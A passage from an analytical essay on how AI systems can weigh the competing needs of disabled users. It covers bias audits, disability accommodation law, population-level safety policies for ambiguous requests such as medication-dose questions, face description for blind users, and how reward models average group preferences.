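Someone who wants to avoid all three results has to prefer Beth's 60 years to Alice's 45, Alice's 45 to Beth's 35, and Beth's 35 to Beth's 60, which is circular. A reward model's scores can't represent circular preferences, so a system trained on them would have to accept one of the three results. John and colleagues reply that it can be right to choose a smaller benefit when its recipient is worse off. That is true, but it doesn't obviously help here, since Alice and Beth are equally badly off without treatment.

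### How well a system serves each group

A developer could avoid these arguments by measuring how well the system serves each user group. The worst-off group would be the one that gets the worst service, whether or not its members' lives are going well. Developers can test this without asking users about their welfare.

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 language models with 234 ordinary questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. It paired each question with nine versions that each mentioned a type of disability, which made 2,106 pairs. For example, it paired a question about how parents can support children's education at home with the same question about children with vision impairments. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Its scores agreed well with those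 of human raters (a rank correlation of 0.84).

Panda and colleagues counted how often the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the ordinary one. This share ranged from 22.8% for Phi-3.5-mini to 56.8% for the smallest Qwen model. It was 29.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 48.8% for GPT-4o. By topic, it was highest for technology (47.7%) and lowest for education (34.2%). Some mistakes were basic, such as suggesting captions for blind people or a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions.

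These shares show only how often an answer got worse, though Panda and colleagues sometimes describe them as the size of the drop in quality. As in Upadhyay and colleagues' test of simplified answers, gains don't offset losses, so random variation inflates the result. This is a particular problem for the two measures of tone, on which nearly every model scored between 50% and 60%, about what random variation alone would produce. Some of the loss is probably real, though, because a separate test found that Llama-3.1-8B's average score for answer quality was significantly lower on questions about vision impairments.

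Even a real loss might not be bias, because a model might do worse on any specialised question, and how to support a blind child's education is more specialised than how to support a child's education. The comparison also concerns questions about disabled people, many of them from parents, teachers or managers. Upadhyay and colleagues came closer to measuring how a model treats disabled users, because they kept the question the same and changed only what the user disclosed.

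Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, used the same nine categories to ask which disabilities models leave out. They gave 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible. GPT-4.1 recorded which categories each answer covered and rated the depth of coverage from 0 to 3, where 3 required several concrete details. Average coverage ranged from 43.5% of the categories for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 63.8% for GPT-4.1.

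| Type of disability | AccessEval: answers that scored lower, all models | Dash and colleagues: GPT-4.1 answers that covered it | Dash and colleagues: GPT-4.1 answers that covered it in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 37.0% | 91.4% | 34.3% |
| Hearing | 42.2% | 80.0% | 8.6% |
| Speech | 47.6% | 25.7% | 2.9% |
| Mobility | 42.1% | 88.6% | 28.6% |
| Neurological | 42.5% | 65.7% | 2.9% |
| Genetic and developmental | 41.1% | 40.0% | 0% |
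| Learning | 37.1% | 68.6% | 5.7% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 36.2% | 62.9% | 2.9% |
| Mental health | 37.2% | 51.4% | 0% |

Speech impairments got the least coverage in one audit and had the most answers that scored lower in the other. Otherwise, the two audits don't agree closely, so a system can regularly include a group and still give it poor advice. GPT-4.1 rarely left out mobility impairments, for example, but the models in AccessEval often gave worse answers when a question mentioned them.

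The coverage scores have weaknesses too. A good answer doesn't have to mention all nine categories, and the limit of 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, left little room for detail on each category. GPT-4.1 also drafted the questions and judged the answers, which may have helped it rank first. When the researchers gave four smaller models a prompt that listed all nine categories, coverage rose by only three to five percentage points. Every model in both audits dates from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better.

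The audit still shows how averages can mislead. Cohere's Command R had the second-highest average coverage of the 17 models, at 62.2%, but it covered speech impairments in only 4 of its 35 answers, the lowest score of any model in any category. A designer who applied maximin to the nine groups would therefore rank it last. Cohere's Command A would rank first, because it covered even its worst category in 10 of 35 answers. GPT-4.1 covered its worst in 9, so the difference between those two could easily be chance.

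A more general limitation of service scores is that they describe the system, not its users. A developer could close the gap between two groups by giving the better-served group worse answers. A group could also get excellent answers from an assistant yet be shut out of nearly everything else.

### Choosing what to fix first

Suppose a company can afford one improvement to its customer-service assistant. Blind customers can't submit the forms it sends, though they seem as content as anyone else. Customers with depression have the lowest welfare. The assistant already works well for them, but a more patient style would help them a little. Its answers about speech impairments score worst in tests, but few customers ask about the subject. Slightly faster replies would please everybody and add the most total welfare.

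A designer who maximises expected benefit would speed up the replies. One who gives priority to people with the lowest welfare would make the assistant more patient, and one who compares test scores across groups would improve the answers about speech. A designer who looks at what customers are able to do would fix the forms first. Barnes's view also supports fixing the forms, because the company created that barrier.

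Capabilities seem the best of these measures for access conflicts. Designers who use them only have to judge whether customers can do what they came to do, not whether blindness is a misfortune or how happy each customer is. Service scores are an easy way to find problems worth investigating, such as the neglect of speech impairments. Expected benefit is a reasonable guide when the assistant is choosing between two ways of helping the same person, as Harris allowed for QALYs. When it is choosing between people, one person's expected benefit may be low only because someone has already put them at a disadvantage.

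## The duty to accommodate and its limits

Disability law requires a company to consider whether an employee needs a change in order to take part and, if so, whether making it would be an excessive burden. It doesn't usually require the company to work out which option produces the most welfare. Suppose a blind employee asks for the meeting assistant to speak its updates, and ninety colleagues find the voice annoying. A welfare calculation would include the colleagues' annoyance. Under disability law, the company owes the change to this employee in particular, so the number of annoyed colleagues does not cancel the duty, though the duty can end if the change would be an excessive burden.

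Small annoyances also don't count under limited aggregation, but enough losses comparable to one person's loss would still outweigh that loss. The duty to accommodate, by contrast, is limited mainly by how much strain it puts on whoever owes it.

### What the duty requires

The UN disability convention requires "reasonable accommodation", meaning changes that are necessary and appropriate in a particular case and don't impose an undue burden. In *General comment No. 6* (2018), the UN's Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities considers a change reasonable if it achieves its purpose and suits the person who needs it, and rejects the everyday reading of "reasonable" as a compromise over cost. Cost matters only at the next stage, when a company may argue that the burden is too great. Captions too inaccurate to follow would therefore not be a reasonable accommodation for a deaf employee,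 even if they were free. A sign-language interpreter would be reasonable, so the company could refuse to provide one only by showing that it couldn't bear the expense.

The committee gives most of the responsibility to the company, which must discuss the barrier with the employee, prove that the burden would be excessive, and give its reasons promptly. The company must also consider its overall assets, not just one department's budget. The duty can arise without a request if the company should have realised that someone might need an accommodation. AI may make this more common. If an assistant's logs show that one employee never reacts to spoken updates, the company may find it hard to claim it didn't know, although searching the logs for signs of disability would invade employees' privacy.

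The main US law is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. It requires employers to accommodate disabled employees unless this would cause "undue hardship", meaning significant difficulty or expense given the employer's size and resources. Businesses and public bodies must change their policies when disabled customers need it, unless the change would "fundamentally alter" what they offer, according to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions about Service Animals and the ADA*.

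A change can be a fundamental alteration even if it is easy to make. For example, adding captions to an AI tutor's French listening test would turn it into a reading test.

### Does the cost limit bring weighing back in?

There is a good case that it does. The UN committee judges whether a burden is disproportionate by comparing the change with its aim. The factors it lists as relevant include money, benefits to third parties and "negative impacts on other persons". If a company may count effects on other people, it can probably add them up, including the voice's effects on the ninety colleagues.

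Guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ADA's employment rules, describes a case where customers' preferences could justify refusing an accommodation. A nightclub waiter who can't see well in dim light asks the club to turn up its lights. Brighter lighting would be inexpensive, but the club could probably refuse if it would ruin the atmosphere or make the show hard to see.

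The European Accessibility Act, an EU law on consumer products and services, comes even closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A firm that claims a disproportionate burden has to compare its costs with the estimated benefit to disabled people, taking into account how much and how often people use the product. This seems to make it easier to refuse a feature that would help very few people, although protecting small groups is one of the main reasons to have a duty.

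Whether an employer must accommodate an employee can depend on the employer's resources, even when the costs and benefits look the same. Suppose captions cost £6,000 a year and would let one deaf employee follow meetings. That cost is 0.01% of income for a company with an income of £60 million but 10% for a charity with an income of £60,000, so only the charity could plausibly claim undue burden.

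A utilitarian could reply that losing £6,000 harms a small charity more than a large company, so the utilitarian sum would also favour captions at the company. It often would. But suppose the company showed that spending the £6,000 on better coffee for 5,000 employees would produce slightly more total welfare. The sum would then favour the coffee, but the duty would still require the company to provide the captions, because it can easily afford them.

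The burden of proof also falls on the company, so if nobody knows how much a change would disrupt its work, the company has to make the change. Someone maximising expected welfare would instead have to guess at the disruption and include the guess in the total.

The nightclub example is also less damaging than it looks, because a brightly lit nightclub may no longer offer what its customers came for. The same guidance doesn't let an employer refuse an accommodation because of disruption caused by colleagues' fears or prejudices about a disability.

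The limit on how much burden an accommodation may impose brings back some weighing of people's needs, but on terms that favour the disabled person. The effect on other people is the least settled part, because the UN committee doesn't specify how serious it must be or whether small effects add up. The most sensible reading is that only serious effects count. The company would then ignore the ninety colleagues' annoyance, but would have to consider the participant who can't follow the meeting at all when the assistant speaks.

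### A service dog and an allergy

That participant may have a right to accommodation too. US officials have long dealt with a similar conflict between people who rely on service dogs and people who are allergic to them. Under the Department of Justice's 2011 guidance, *Service Animals*, when a dog user and an allergic person have to spend time in the same classroom or homeless shelter, the school or shelter should accommodate both by assigning them, if possible, to different parts of the room or to different rooms.

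Under this advice, the school only has to find an arrangement that works for everyone. It doesn't have to rank the two people by deciding whether blindness is worse than an allergy or counting how many pupils have each.

The department's other rules are less neutral. A business can't refuse service to someone with a service dog because of someone else's allergy, and it can't isolate dog users from other customers. A hotel can't restrict dog users to designated rooms out of consideration for other guests. But a boarding school may keep service dogs out of a dormitory area reserved for students with dog allergies, according to the department's answers to common questions. So the dog user can go almost anywhere by default, and the allergic person gets priority only where someone has set space aside. One possible reason for the difference is that the reserved area leaves the rest of the dormitory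 open to dog users, while the hotel's policy would close most of the building to them.

The department gives no rule for cases where separation is impossible. Two of its other examples involve limited space. A service dog can generally ride in an ambulance with its handler, but the crew should send it separately if the ambulance is crowded and the dog would interfere with treatment. If a diner has two service dogs and only one fits under the table, staff may ask the diner to leave the other outside. Neither example involves two people with conflicting access needs, so the guidance leaves open what a shelter with one small room should do. It also isn't legally binding.

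A developer could still try to separate people before ranking their needs. The meeting assistant can't move its voice to one side of the room, but it could save its spoken updates for agreed pauses. The easily distracted participant would then miss less of the discussion, and the blind participant would get the same information slightly later.

The rules on questions are useful too. If it isn't obvious that a dog is a service dog, staff may ask only whether the person needs it because of a disability and what task it performs. They can't ask about the disability itself or demand documents. An AI system would be following much the same rule if it asked users what goes wrong without a setting but didn't ask for a diagnosis.

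### What the law asks of AI systems

Legislators wrote many of these rules with workplaces, shops and websites in mind, but some also apply to AI. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect. A shopping assistant could break the rule by pressing people with intellectual disabilities into ruinous purchases, but probably not by simply serving them badly, because poor service alone isn't exploitation.

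The AI Act also requires developers of "high-risk" systems to meet the EU's accessibility standards. High-risk uses include hiring, education and access to essential public services. An assistant that only posts meeting updates would probably not be high-risk, but one that scored employees on their contributions probably would. The deadline for most high-risk systems was originally August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

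The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to products such as phones and ticket machines and to services such as online shopping and consumer banking. The Act would normally cover a bank's chatbot as part of the bank's service. Very small service providers are exempt, and other firms can claim an exception if complying would fundamentally alter the product or service or impose a disproportionate burden on them.

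US rules that set a technical standard for websites and apps apply mainly to public bodies. Under a 2024 rule, state and local governments must meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, including those on text descriptions for images and sufficient contrast. The rule also covers content they provide through a contract or licence, so a city can't avoid it by buying its chatbot from a supplier. The federal health department has similar requirements for organisations it funds (HHS, 2026). For private businesses, work on equivalent web rules is "paused indefinitely", according to Palamountain (2026), although the ADA's general duties still apply to them.

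| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| EU AI Act: accessibility of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 for most | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| European Accessibility Act | 28 June 2025 | Unchanged |
| US state and local governments serving 50,000 people or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
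| Smaller US governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| Organisations with HHS funding and 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
| Smaller organisations with HHS funding | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

The Justice Department postponed governments' compliance dates four days before the first deadline. In *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), it explains that it had overestimated governments' staff and technology. It had expected more from AI, but judged in April 2026 that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. Governments were also using generative AI to produce new content that might be inaccessible. By November, Sims (2026) already described the extended timeline as tight in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*.

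The department describes the postponement as a balance between the burdens on governments and access for disabled people, and accepts that some people will have to request accessible documents and wait for them. The National Federation of the Blind had argued that the rule was already a compromise, and that governments did not have to do anything that would cause an undue burden. The department answered that governments would still face lawsuits and waste time preparing a defence. But that defence excuses only governments that would face an undue burden, while the postponement also gives an extra year to those that could easily have met the deadline.

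None of these laws ranks one disabled user's needs above another's. The web guidelines also barely cover the quality of a chatbot's answers. A chatbot could work perfectly with a screen reader and still leave out the equations when a blind user asks about option pricing.

### When a cheap tool replaces a person

A legal duty with a cost limit gives organisations a reason to look for the cheapest accommodation that seems adequate. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, reviewed 76 publications, mostly from 2019 to 2023, and recorded 175 instances of harm. They identify a pattern of "rushed or forced adoption", in which organisations adopt assistive AI prematurely to meet their obligations at minimal cost, and so undermine the support that people already have. For example, an organisation might replace its human interpreters with a cheap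 automatic sign-language translator that works badly, and so appear to provide access while leaving deaf people's needs unmet.

The review doesn't show how often this happens. Many of the instances come from interviews or researchers' own concerns, and the tools have improved since most of the papers came out. But the incentive remains, because an interpreter can start to look like a disproportionate expense once an automatic translator is available at a tenth of the price.

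Under the UN committee's reading of "reasonable", a translator that doesn't work isn't an accommodation, however cheap it is. But someone has to notice that it doesn't work. Wang and colleagues describe a second pattern, in which people can't check an assistive tool's output. A deaf employee who can't hear the speaker may not know that the translation is wrong, and hearing managers who don't sign can't check it either.

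Standard tests can also miss the problem. Developers often score captions by the share of words they get wrong, but punctuation errors hinder deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers more than spelling mistakes do. Captions could therefore score well even if a company's deaf employees struggle to follow them. It would be safer to keep the interpreter until those employees have compared it with the captions and agreed to the change.

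Automation can also leave people with nobody to ask for an accommodation. The review mentions an Amazon delivery driver with endometriosis, a painful condition that bumpy roads made worse. The platform assigned her routes with bumpy roads and did not allow alternatives. A human dispatcher might have swapped two routes with very little trouble.

### Cases the duty leaves open

In some conflicts, no one has a duty to accommodate. Gorman and their spouse disagree about subtitles at home, and neither is the other's employer. A streaming service might owe each of them a way to turn subtitles on or off, but it can't settle which setting they should use on a shared screen.

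In other cases, the same company owes the duty to two people and can't fulfil it for both. If two deaf employees have meetings at the same time and the company can afford a second interpreter, it should hire one. If no second interpreter is available that day, the duty doesn't determine which employee gets the one interpreter. The same is true of the blind participant and the easily distracted one once the company has tried every way of separating them. The company would then need another rule for choosing, such as comparing how much each person would miss or having them take turns.

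The duty also applies only when a person has a disability. Someone with a pushchair may need extra time at a crossing as much as someone with a walking frame does, and a new employee who is still learning English may need a written agenda as much as an autistic colleague does. The company may have good reasons to help them, but disability law doesn't require it to.

An accommodation is made for a particular person, but a chatbot may give the same answer to millions of strangers. A frank answer about medicine doses can endanger a user at risk of overdose, but that user is unlikely to request an accommodation, and the developer can't discuss one with someone it can't identify. Making the answer more guarded for everyone could fail other users who need the information, including disabled people who manage their own medication.

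## One rule for users the system cannot tell apart

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the largest safe daily dose of a common painkiller. The question could come from an office worker with a bad back, a disabled person who manages their own medication, or someone thinking about an overdose. If all three type the same words, the developer has to choose one policy for them all.

### How much harm justifies a restriction

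The developer can compare a frank answer with a restricted one by adding up what each does to the people asking. Let $p$ be the share of them who are at risk, $h$ the extra harm that the frank answer does to each of those people on average, and $c$ the cost of the restricted answer to each of the others. A weight $w$ above 1 gives extra importance to harm to the at-risk group, as the priority view would if they are worse off. Restricting is better when

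$$p\,h\,w > (1-p)\,c$$

If $p$ is 0.15%, the weighted harm to each person at risk must be more than $0.9985/0.0015$, or about 666, times the loss to each of the other users.

That is less than it sounds, because a serious harm can easily be thousands of times worse than an inconvenience. Suppose the frank answer harms each at-risk user as much as being stranded harmed the man on the crossing, an average loss of about 12,600 seconds of life. With no extra weight, the restriction is worthwhile if it takes less than about 19 seconds from each of the other users. Reading an added sentence about overdoses takes less time than that, but ringing a pharmacy after a refusal takes far longer.

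People can easily overestimate $h$, which measures how much more harm the frank answer does than a refusal, not how bad a death would be. The packet already gives the maximum dose, so the frank answer may add little harm. A refusal can also harm someone at risk if it ends a conversation that might have led them to get help. If the refusal did more harm than the frank answer, $h$ would be negative and there would be no case for restricting the answer.

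It is just as easy to mistake $p$ for the share of people at risk among all users, when it should be their share among those who ask the question. If people at risk are 30 times as likely as others to ask about maximum doses, the required ratio falls from 666 to about 22. It stays at 666 for a question that both groups are equally likely to ask, such as how to cook pasta.

The rule also assumes that small burdens add up across users. Someone who accepts limited aggregation would ignore a trivial $c$, however many users bore it.

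### What the developers tell their models

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic gives similar advice without the algebra. Claude usually can't verify whom it is talking to, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Claude should decline some very dangerous requests even if only one user in a million would use the answer to harm others. It can help with other requests even if most people who send them have bad intentions, as long as the possible harm is small or the benefits are large.

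Those examples concern users who would harm someone else. The painkiller question is harder because the person at risk is the person asking, and they have some claim to make their own decisions. Anthropic asks Claude to care about both autonomy and wellbeing, but doesn't give a value for $w$.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get a list without detailed instructions, even though a thief could send the same message. OpenAI accepts this risk because withholding all knowledge that someone might misuse would be impractical, and because it can act against the accounts of people who misuse it. The second reason is weaker for the painkiller question,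 because closing an account doesn't help a user who has already come to harm.

The presumption no longer holds when the context suggests danger. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. OpenAI says the assistant should express concern and point to crisis support, and should not name a shop. The rule supports this answer because the share of people sending that message who are at risk is probably far above 0.15%, and the others, many of whom might be moving out, can find a hardware shop in seconds.

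OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume that a user asking how to use a chainsaw is a beginner if it knows nothing about their experience. A novice could lose a hand without safety advice, and an expert needs only a moment to read it.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Both dealt largely with teenagers, and neither summary mentions a change to the rules above. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it writes such rules partly because the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. Explicit rules also make the assistant's answers to similar requests more consistent. This helps users predict its answers, but the chosen policy may still be wrong for some of them.

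### ChatGPT's safeguards

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) put the number at over a million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

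This is a rough guide to $p$. Some people at risk never mention it, and OpenAI's detection system wrongly flags some who are not at risk. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are rare, small changes in how it measures them can greatly change the estimate. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users. Taken alone, that share would raise the required ratio to about 1,428, but the groups overlap, so a developer can't just add the shares together.

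A detection system lets the developer replace one policy with two. Suppose it flags 90% of the people at risk and 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, the numbers would be as follows:

| Users | At risk | Not at risk | Weighted harm needed, as a multiple of the cost to each other user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 150 | 99,850 | 666 |
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 7.4 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 6,590 |

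The case for restriction becomes much stronger for flagged users and much weaker for the rest, but about seven of every eight flagged users would not be at risk. With 800 million weekly users, this hypothetical system would wrongly flag about 8 million people a week. Cutting flagged users off from medical information would do serious harm.

OpenAI chose a milder response for some of these conversations. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model that applied its safety guidelines more consistently. A wrongly flagged user would mainly have to wait longer. In October 2025, OpenAI judged that its faster model handled these conversations equally well and began using it instead, which shortened the wait.

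In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also reported that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, because they tended to underestimate how serious it was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the filters' thresholds. A more sensitive filter catches more dangerous cases but usually flags more harmless ones too.

That same October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He added that OpenAI had new tools and had mitigated the serious problems, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

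About two weeks later, OpenAI reported that its updates had led to an estimated 65% drop in the rate of answers that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. On a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, automated graders judged 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77% for its predecessor. The clinicians who helped assess the models agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of answers, so what counts as acceptable is uncertain.

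These figures show that the answers improved, but not how much harm the bad answers had done or how much the safeguards burdened everyone else. Without estimates of $h$ and $c$, nobody can use the figures to check whether OpenAI relaxed its restrictions by the right amount.

OpenAI has since published a little evidence about $c$. In 2026 it tested short safety summaries that help ChatGPT detect danger building up over a conversation. It found that answers in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference for either. This is encouraging, though an average preference could easily miss a small group of users whose answers got much worse.

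### When the cost falls on another small group

The retirement of GPT-4o shows how this could happen. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. Some disabled users said they had relied on it. OpenAI didn't present the retirement as a safety measure in its release notes, but safety would have been one argument for it. Clinicians had found that a newer model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

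Suppose a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons because it puts 0.15% of users at risk. Another 0.5% are disabled users who each lose 100 units of welfare, while everyone else loses 0.1. The average loss per user is then about 0.6 units, and disabled users bear more than four-fifths of the total. If everyone's welfare counts equally, withdrawing the model is better only if it spares each person at risk more than about 400 units of harm. A developer who assumed that disabled users also lost only 0.1 would put the figure at about 67.

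The disabled users may be badly off too, so adding a weight doesn't settle the matter. If the developer gives triple weight to the at-risk group alone, the required harm falls from 400 units to about 133, but if both groups get triple weight, it falls only to about 355. Some people may also both benefit from the model and be at risk from it.

These benefits and risks can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of people's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. An autistic user who plans every day with a chatbot may depend on it heavily without such harm, and the planning may help them see other people more often. Measuring how often someone uses the chatbot, or how upset they are to lose it, wouldn't show whether their dependence is harmful.

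A developer can make withdrawing a model less disruptive by giving people time to prepare. When OpenAI announced the retirement of two other models in May 2026, it gave users of GPT-4.5 30 days' notice and users of o3 90 days. Longer notice lets a disabled user test replacements and rebuild their routines. It also prolongs any risk from the old model, so it makes most sense when that model is merely outdated.

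### Describing faces to blind users

In the cases so far, the people a policy protects are users. But when a blind person asks an AI system to describe someone's face, a policy protects the person in the picture, who may never have used the system.

OpenAI faced this problem in 2023, when it gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images and tested it with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. That July, Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, told The New York Times that the app had stopped describing people's faces. He thought blind people should have the same access to that information as sighted people.

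According to OpenAI's system card for the image tool, a safety report from that September, blind testers wanted to know what they and the people they met looked like, but analysing faces could invade people's privacy and produce biased descriptions. OpenAI decided to develop safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone. It hoped eventually to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do.

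Microsoft had already made an exception of this kind in 2022. It stopped selling general access to tools that guess people's emotions or age from their faces, but kept them available for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its own app for blind people.

Smart glasses worsen the conflict because the wearer can point a camera at everyone they pass. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used Meta's camera glasses with a face search engine and a language model to find strangers' names and home addresses. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its glasses, and had earlier considered offering it first at a conference for blind people. Blind people would benefit from the feature, but launching it at their conference could make a product for the general public harder to criticise.

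Value-sensitive design, an approach developed by the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues, is useful here. Designers list the people who will use a technology and the non-users it will affect. They then work out which values are at stake for each, study what these people think, and look for technical features that support or undermine those values.

Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) applied this approach in *The Watcher and the Watched*. They surveyed 750 people walking through a public plaza while a camera showed the scene live in a nearby office. Most thought they should have some privacy even in public. In a second study, they interviewed people watching the screen and people in the plaza. Across the two studies, more women than men expressed concerns. A company that tested face recognition only with people wearing its glasses would miss the views of the people being watched.

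The policy rule needs another term for the person in the picture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that learning a stranger's name is worth 0.5 units to a curious sighted user and 50 to a blind user, and that the stranger loses 1 unit of privacy either way. The system should refuse the sighted user even if nobody misuses the feature, but naming the stranger for the blind user produces a net gain of 49 units. If one in 10,000 users of an app only for blind people were a stalker, refusing every user would still be worse than naming strangers unless each stalker did more than about 490,000 units of weighted harm.

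This is a reasonable argument for giving accessibility apps more freedom than general ones, but it has two weaknesses. Stalkers can download an accessibility app too, so the share of its users who misuse it would probably rise once it offered what other apps refused. The calculation also assumes that the system may trade away a stranger's privacy without asking the stranger.

The system can avoid much of the conflict by treating description separately from identification. It can tell a blind user that the person opposite is smiling and has grey hair, which any sighted person in the room can see, without giving that person's name. It could name only people whom the user has added with their agreement. Envision, which makes glasses for blind people, already lets users teach the device the faces of people they know. The wearer could then find a friend in a crowded café without the device identifying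 strangers.

### Age checks

A system that could tell its users apart would not need a single policy for all of them. OpenAI has gone furthest in separating users by age. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically moves users into a more protected version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. This version has stronger safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and explicit content. Parents who link their accounts can receive alerts in a few high-risk situations.

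An age check helps when an answer is more dangerous for teenagers than for adults, because adults can still get the frank version. But OpenAI accepts that its automated systems can make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Windows Report's *ChatGPT for Teens* says OpenAI originally planned to use the under-18 version whenever it was unsure of a user's age, and to let adults verify theirs. This protects more teenagers, but adults whom the system misjudges get the under-18 version unless they verify their age.

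If the age estimate depends on how people write or what they ask about, it could mistake adults with intellectual disabilities for teenagers more often than it does other adults. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so we can't know whether this happens. Some disabled people also find it harder to produce an identity document or take a usable photograph of their face.

Even a perfect age check would leave users with different needs in each age group. A 16-year-old with a chronic illness may need plain information about doses, and most people at risk of suicide are adults.

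### Opt-ins and disclosure

An opt-in lets users ask for the less restricted version. When the harm comes from surprise, as with graphic images, this works well because people who would find them upsetting can leave the setting off. It works badly if the people at risk want what endangers them. If they were twice as likely as others to switch on frank answers about overdoses, the required ratio among those who opted in would fall from 666 to 333. People who opt in probably value the frank answers more, though, which raises $c$ and has the opposite effect.

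Users can also opt in to protection. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to let people add trusted contacts to ChatGPT. Someone who knows they have periods of severe depression could choose a contact while they are well. This respects their judgment better than a restriction for everyone, but it doesn't protect people who never expected to need it.

Users can also disclose facts about themselves. Anthropic allows Claude to be more forthcoming about maximum medication doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people can pretend to be doctors. A statement should change the policy only to the extent that honest users are more likely than users at risk to make it. Anyone can type "I'm a nurse", and people would soon learn to do so if it reliably got them an answer.

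OpenAI uses this reasoning to limit political persuasion. ChatGPT should not tailor arguments about a candidate to a user, even one who asks to be persuaded, because anyone could evade the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. But if a system ignores what users reveal, a disabled person who explains why they need exact dose information would get the same guarded answer as everyone else. Disclosing a disability can also lead to a simplified answer, so the user may take that risk for no benefit.

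Developers can often do better by changing the answer than by trying to tell users apart. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced its earlier style of refusal with "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can and is open about what it withholds. For the painkiller question, the chatbot could give the daily limit on the packet, warn that an overdose can cause serious damage before the person feels ill, and tell anyone who has taken too much to get emergency help at once. The person with the bad back spends a few extra seconds reading, the disabled user gets the number they need, and someone who has already taken too much learns not to wait for symptoms.

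## What ratings and behaviour reveal about need

A developer choosing between a frank answer and a guarded one needs to know how much each would help or harm different users. Developers rarely measure this directly and usually rely on ratings or records of what users do. Both are fairly good evidence of which option a person picks, but much weaker evidence of how much that person stands to lose.

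### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for predicting which of two options a person will choose. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

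The formula suits one person, or several people who agree apart from random variation. When groups disagree, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show, a single reward model fits the average of their choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_u \eta_u \, P_u(A \succ B)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the share of comparisons that come from group $u$, and $P_u$ is the probability that a member of that group picks A. Suppose 90% of comparisons come from people who pick A 62% of the time, and 10% from people who almost never pick it. The model learns that A wins about 56% of the time and gives A a slightly higher score. The result matches the preferences of nobody in either group, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe it as the preferences of a "mythical user".

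Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training can turn a slight lead into near certainty. An average of 56% gives A a lead of about 0.24 points. If the language model starts out producing A and B equally often, and the developer pushes it towards high scores hard enough to multiply that lead by 10, it will produce A 92% of the time.

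### What happens to the smaller group

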